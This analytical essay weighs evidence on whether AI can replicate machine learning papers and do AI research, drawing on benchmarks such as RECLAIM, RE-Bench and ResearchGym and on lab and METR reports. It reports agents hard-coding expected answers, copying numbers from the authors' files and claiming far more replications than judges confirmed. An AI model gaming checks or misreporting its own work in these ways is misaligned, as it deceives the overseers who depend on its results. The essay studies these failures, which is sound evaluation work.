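The most deceptive failure is hard-coding, where an agent writes the expected answer into its program instead of producing it by experiment. One Replica task came from the paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills by exploring a game. The figure to be reproduced tests whether those skills help with new tasks. In Claude's best attempt, the agent learned nothing, because Claude supplied a ready-made library of the skills needed for the test. The figure could look right, and only someone who read the code would notice. In *RECLAIM*, agents in 9 of the 400 runs reported a number that had come with the authors' files. Salunkhe and colleagues' judge traces each number back to the run that produced it, and gives a zero if no run did.

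Shrinking an experiment can also remove what it is meant to test, although using a smaller dataset is often fine. Another Replica figure shows how much an AI reviewer of papers improves by reflecting on its own reviews. The original method used five rounds of reflection, but GPT-5.5's version used a single round of criticism, and the improvement almost vanished. A reader who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that the original result was exaggerated. Abid describes a related problem at ICML, where some experiments were too short to reach the point at which a claim stopped holding.

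Agents also stop early, a problem that more computing power alone would not have fixed. In *RECLAIM*, failed attempts used an average of 29% of the processor time available to them. On the most demanding papers, the agents used about 6% of the available time and succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts. Similarly, in PaperBench in 2025, the agents' finished programs ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although they could have run for 12 hours.

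The most common mistake in *RECLAIM*, made in 63 runs, was to rebuild the original paper's method without checking any part of it against that paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild something tended to make this check before starting the compute-heavy part of the experiment.

Agents' reports of their own success are also unreliable. In *RECLAIM*, agents claimed 128 replications, but the judge confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 when it had achieved 27. Relying on the agents' reports would therefore mean accepting many failures and rejecting some successes.

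In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in a harder kind of research. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, but not the papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model calls. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' authors firmly rejected both results. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated weak negative results as findings and stopped with more than half the money unspent.

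These agents were not asked to replicate a published paper, which would have supplied much of what they lacked, including the hypothesis and the experimental design. So their failure doesn't show that they would fail at replication. If anything, it is encouraging that they completed the engineering. But knowing when an experiment is too small to settle a question also matters in replication, and the agents were bad at it.

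### Is the milestone met?

AI has arguably replicated a paper on its own already, because the challenge's rules allowed participants to use the authors' code and test only some of the claims, and agents have done that much without help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone reproduced the chosen result from each of 27 papers, which its developer did not pick. It had one attempt at each, basic tools and no special training. The survey question was about the best-resourced labs, which would start with a much stronger model. On this reading, the task is already feasible, about nine years before the 2035 date.

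The argument that AI has not done this assumes that "a study" means almost any paper. The best measured success rate is 41% with everything released and 15% without code, and the test left out the papers that are most expensive to reproduce. Salunkhe and colleagues also did part of the job themselves by choosing which result to reproduce. Participants in the challenge had to make that choice and defend their work in a report that satisfied reviewers, so an agent that matches one number has done only part of what they did.

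The lenient reading fits the survey's wording better, since the survey named a standard that permits partial replications using the authors' code. This is a good reason to count the milestone as met for papers with working code and modest computing needs, but it doesn't establish that AI can replicate an arbitrary paper.

Two experiments would do much to settle the question. One is to run the leading models several times on the papers in *RECLAIM*, and have skilled people attempt the same papers with the same resources. If the agents succeeded about as often as the people, their remaining failures would be a weak reason to say the milestone hasn't been reached. The other is to let agents choose the claims, run the experiments and write the reports, then send those reports to the challenge's reviewers without saying who wrote them. The agents' acceptance rate could then be compared with the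 61% of reports that the reviewers accepted in 2022.

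## What engineering benchmarks and claims of automated research add

Most of the evidence about AI doing AI research bears only indirectly on the two milestones, because it concerns either narrower engineering problems or the harder job of discovering something new. An agent that can invent a method and test it properly can almost certainly test one that somebody else has described. Success at original research would therefore be strong evidence that AI can replicate papers, but failure would be much weaker evidence that it can't.

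### Engineering benchmarks

RE-Bench, first released in 2024 by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares agents with people on seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. One is to make a fine-tuning program run faster. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. Only 24% of the attempts matched or beat the reference solutions.

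With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. But the 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, of which only the best counted. The result therefore shows that people gained more from extra attempts, but not how either side would do on a single project lasting four working days.

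Those agents are now two years old. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but they were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's ability. In an internal Anthropic test that resembles RE-Bench's fine-tuning problem, Claude has to make training code run as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that the average speedup rose from about 3x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x with Mythos Preview a year later. An experienced researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The human lead in RE-Bench is therefore a poor guide to how humans and AI compare at engineering in late 2026, at least on tasks where a program can measure success.

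OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) has similarly become less informative. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The best agent at launch, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. People have often discussed the winning solutions online, so models may also have seen them in training. Now that agents have fine-tuned language models in direct tests, neither benchmark adds much evidence about that milestone.

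### Finding the method as well as testing it

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents on something closer to research. It used five papers that had won recognition at leading conferences in 2025, with each paper's new method removed from its code. The agent got the datasets, the scoring program and the older methods used for comparison in the paper, and had to invent a method that beat the older ones. One task was to find a better way to split materials science text into the units that a language model reads.

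Each task ran on a single processor for up to 24 hours. Before testing any agents, Garikaparthi and colleagues put the missing methods back and got close to the published scores, so a broken setup probably doesn't explain the agents' failures. The original scoring programs did the grading, so a well-written report on a bad idea received no credit.

An agent using GPT-5 tried each task three times and beat the supplied methods in 1 of 15 runs. That run, on a method for explaining predictions about data that change over time, also beat the original authors' solution. On average, the agent produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks, most of which test a method on a different dataset. It was overconfident in weak ideas and managed its time badly, and its results stopped improving after about nine hours.

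With so few runs, the agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. The models are also old. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw a similar gap between best and typical results with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but both came out in late 2025. For replication, the poor time management matters more than the weak ideas.

### Papers written by AI

The survey also asked when AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. Grace and colleagues put the date for a 50% chance 19 years away, in about 2042. If the forecast follows the same exponential curve as the rough estimates for the other two tasks, it gives about an 11% chance by the end of 2026.

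In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a program that proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers. Only an automated reviewer graded those papers. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers written by a second version of the program to a workshop at the ICLR conference, with the organisers' consent. One received an average score of 6.33 from human reviewers, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Nobody edited the papers, but people chose the broad topic and picked the three from a larger batch.

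Workshops are easier to get into than the conferences that host them. Sakana put typical acceptance rates at 60–70% for workshops and 20–30% for main conferences, and judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main ICLR conference.

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, got further. In 2025 the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for research on language processing, accepted Zochi's paper on getting chatbots to break their own rules. Intology's staff made the figures and fixed formatting.

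Garikaparthi and colleagues criticise this line of work, including the AI Scientist, for relying on developers' self-reported results. In their view, such systems do well on selected examples but fail under systematic testing. One accepted paper doesn't show how many poor papers the system wrote, or how much the people who chose it contributed. Kirgis and colleagues had outside experts judge two complete AI research projects, and the experts rejected both.

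As with replication, whether AI has met the milestone depends on whether one success is enough. If it is, and if drawing figures doesn't count as help with the research, Zochi met it about 17 years before the forecast date. But the results from Zochi and the AI Scientist don't show that AI can write such papers regularly without people choosing which ones to submit.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

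The Information reported that in October 2025 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki predicted AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, says the first goal has been met. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the 2028 system is supposed to set its own research questions.

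OpenAI based its claim on records of how its researchers use agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may have favoured work that is easy to check.

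These records therefore don't show whether AI has reached either milestone. An intervention could be anything from a small clarification to a correction that rescued the project, and the survey allows neither. But a system that sometimes finishes a day's research task alone could probably fine-tune a small model, which is consistent with the direct tests.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a task a person could do in one hour still adds a full workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

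Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, proposes tracking a different measure, the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Huang and colleagues cite it as finding that Anthropic's models already lead about a quarter of that work.

AI's share of a lab's work doesn't show whether it can complete a project alone. In a lab with four projects, each with four equal stages, AI could do a quarter of the work by completing one whole project or by doing one stage of every project and leaving the rest to people. Only the first case resembles the survey's milestones.

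The same problem affects the figures for code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is a large change in how people work, but someone may still have decided what each piece of code should do.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment. It looked at 129 moments when its staff had taken a poor route, and Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them, against 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 six months earlier. Because Anthropic chose only moments when people had gone wrong, the result doesn't show how often Claude would have gone wrong where people did well.

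### What outside evaluators found

More code does not mean proportionally more research. In a note from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output would mean for a researcher's total output. One of the models in the note treats research as a combination of code C and everything else N:

output = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and code output rises eightfold while everything else stays the same, total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes the new code is as useful as the old. If researchers lack good ideas, much of the extra code may go into testing bad ones. Kwa presents the estimate as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

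METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs.

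METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. But METR had earlier challenged the company's account, finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse (METR, 2026).

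Research can get faster while people still do essential parts of it. In June, METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" leading research projects that last several weeks. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the research group's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Both tests are more demanding than the survey's two milestones, since replicating one paper may take much less than several weeks and requires only one kind of work.

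The METR assessment is more relevant to dating the milestones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much clearer when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Tests on public models will therefore tend to date the survey's milestones too late.

### Automating the job of AI researcher

Respondents also estimated when machines could do an AI researcher's whole job better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues chart that forecast alongside those for three other occupations. In the text, they give a 50% date of 2116 for all human occupations together. That milestone is much harder, so the date for AI researchers should logically be no later.

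Respondents were asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category, with 91 answers, was computing and mathematics, which includes jobs like their own and is where AI then advanced fastest.

The job is still far from fully automated. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning accounts for a tiny share of what its agents write. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last parts of the job will be no harder to automate than the first, which seems optimistic. But even an error of several decades would leave the date well before 2116.

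### A comparison with mathematics

If the forecasts were too late in general, those for other subjects should also be too late. In 2023 the researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050.

AI has settled at least one question that had been open for decades. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers then verified a formal version.

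OpenAI has also published results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company's model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, for a release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026. The manuscripts contain solutions to or progress on 372 of the problems. Choosing a problem and typing one prompt is very little human input, but with a success rate below 10%, someone also has to sort the good results from the bad. Clark describes a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage, as a taste of mostly automated research.

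The survey named a Millennium Prize problem only as an example, so the invariant subspace problem should count. If it does, the mathematics milestone arrived about 24 years before its 50% date. On an exponential curve through that date, the chance of it arriving by the end of 2026 was only about 8%, which gives a Brier score of about 0.85, where 1 is the worst possible. This miss is much larger than the one on fine-tuning, and it makes bad luck on a single task a less convincing explanation for the early results.

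Success with formal proofs is weaker evidence about machine learning research. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones worked. A machine learning experiment may take days, and its result can be wrong for reasons that no program will detect.
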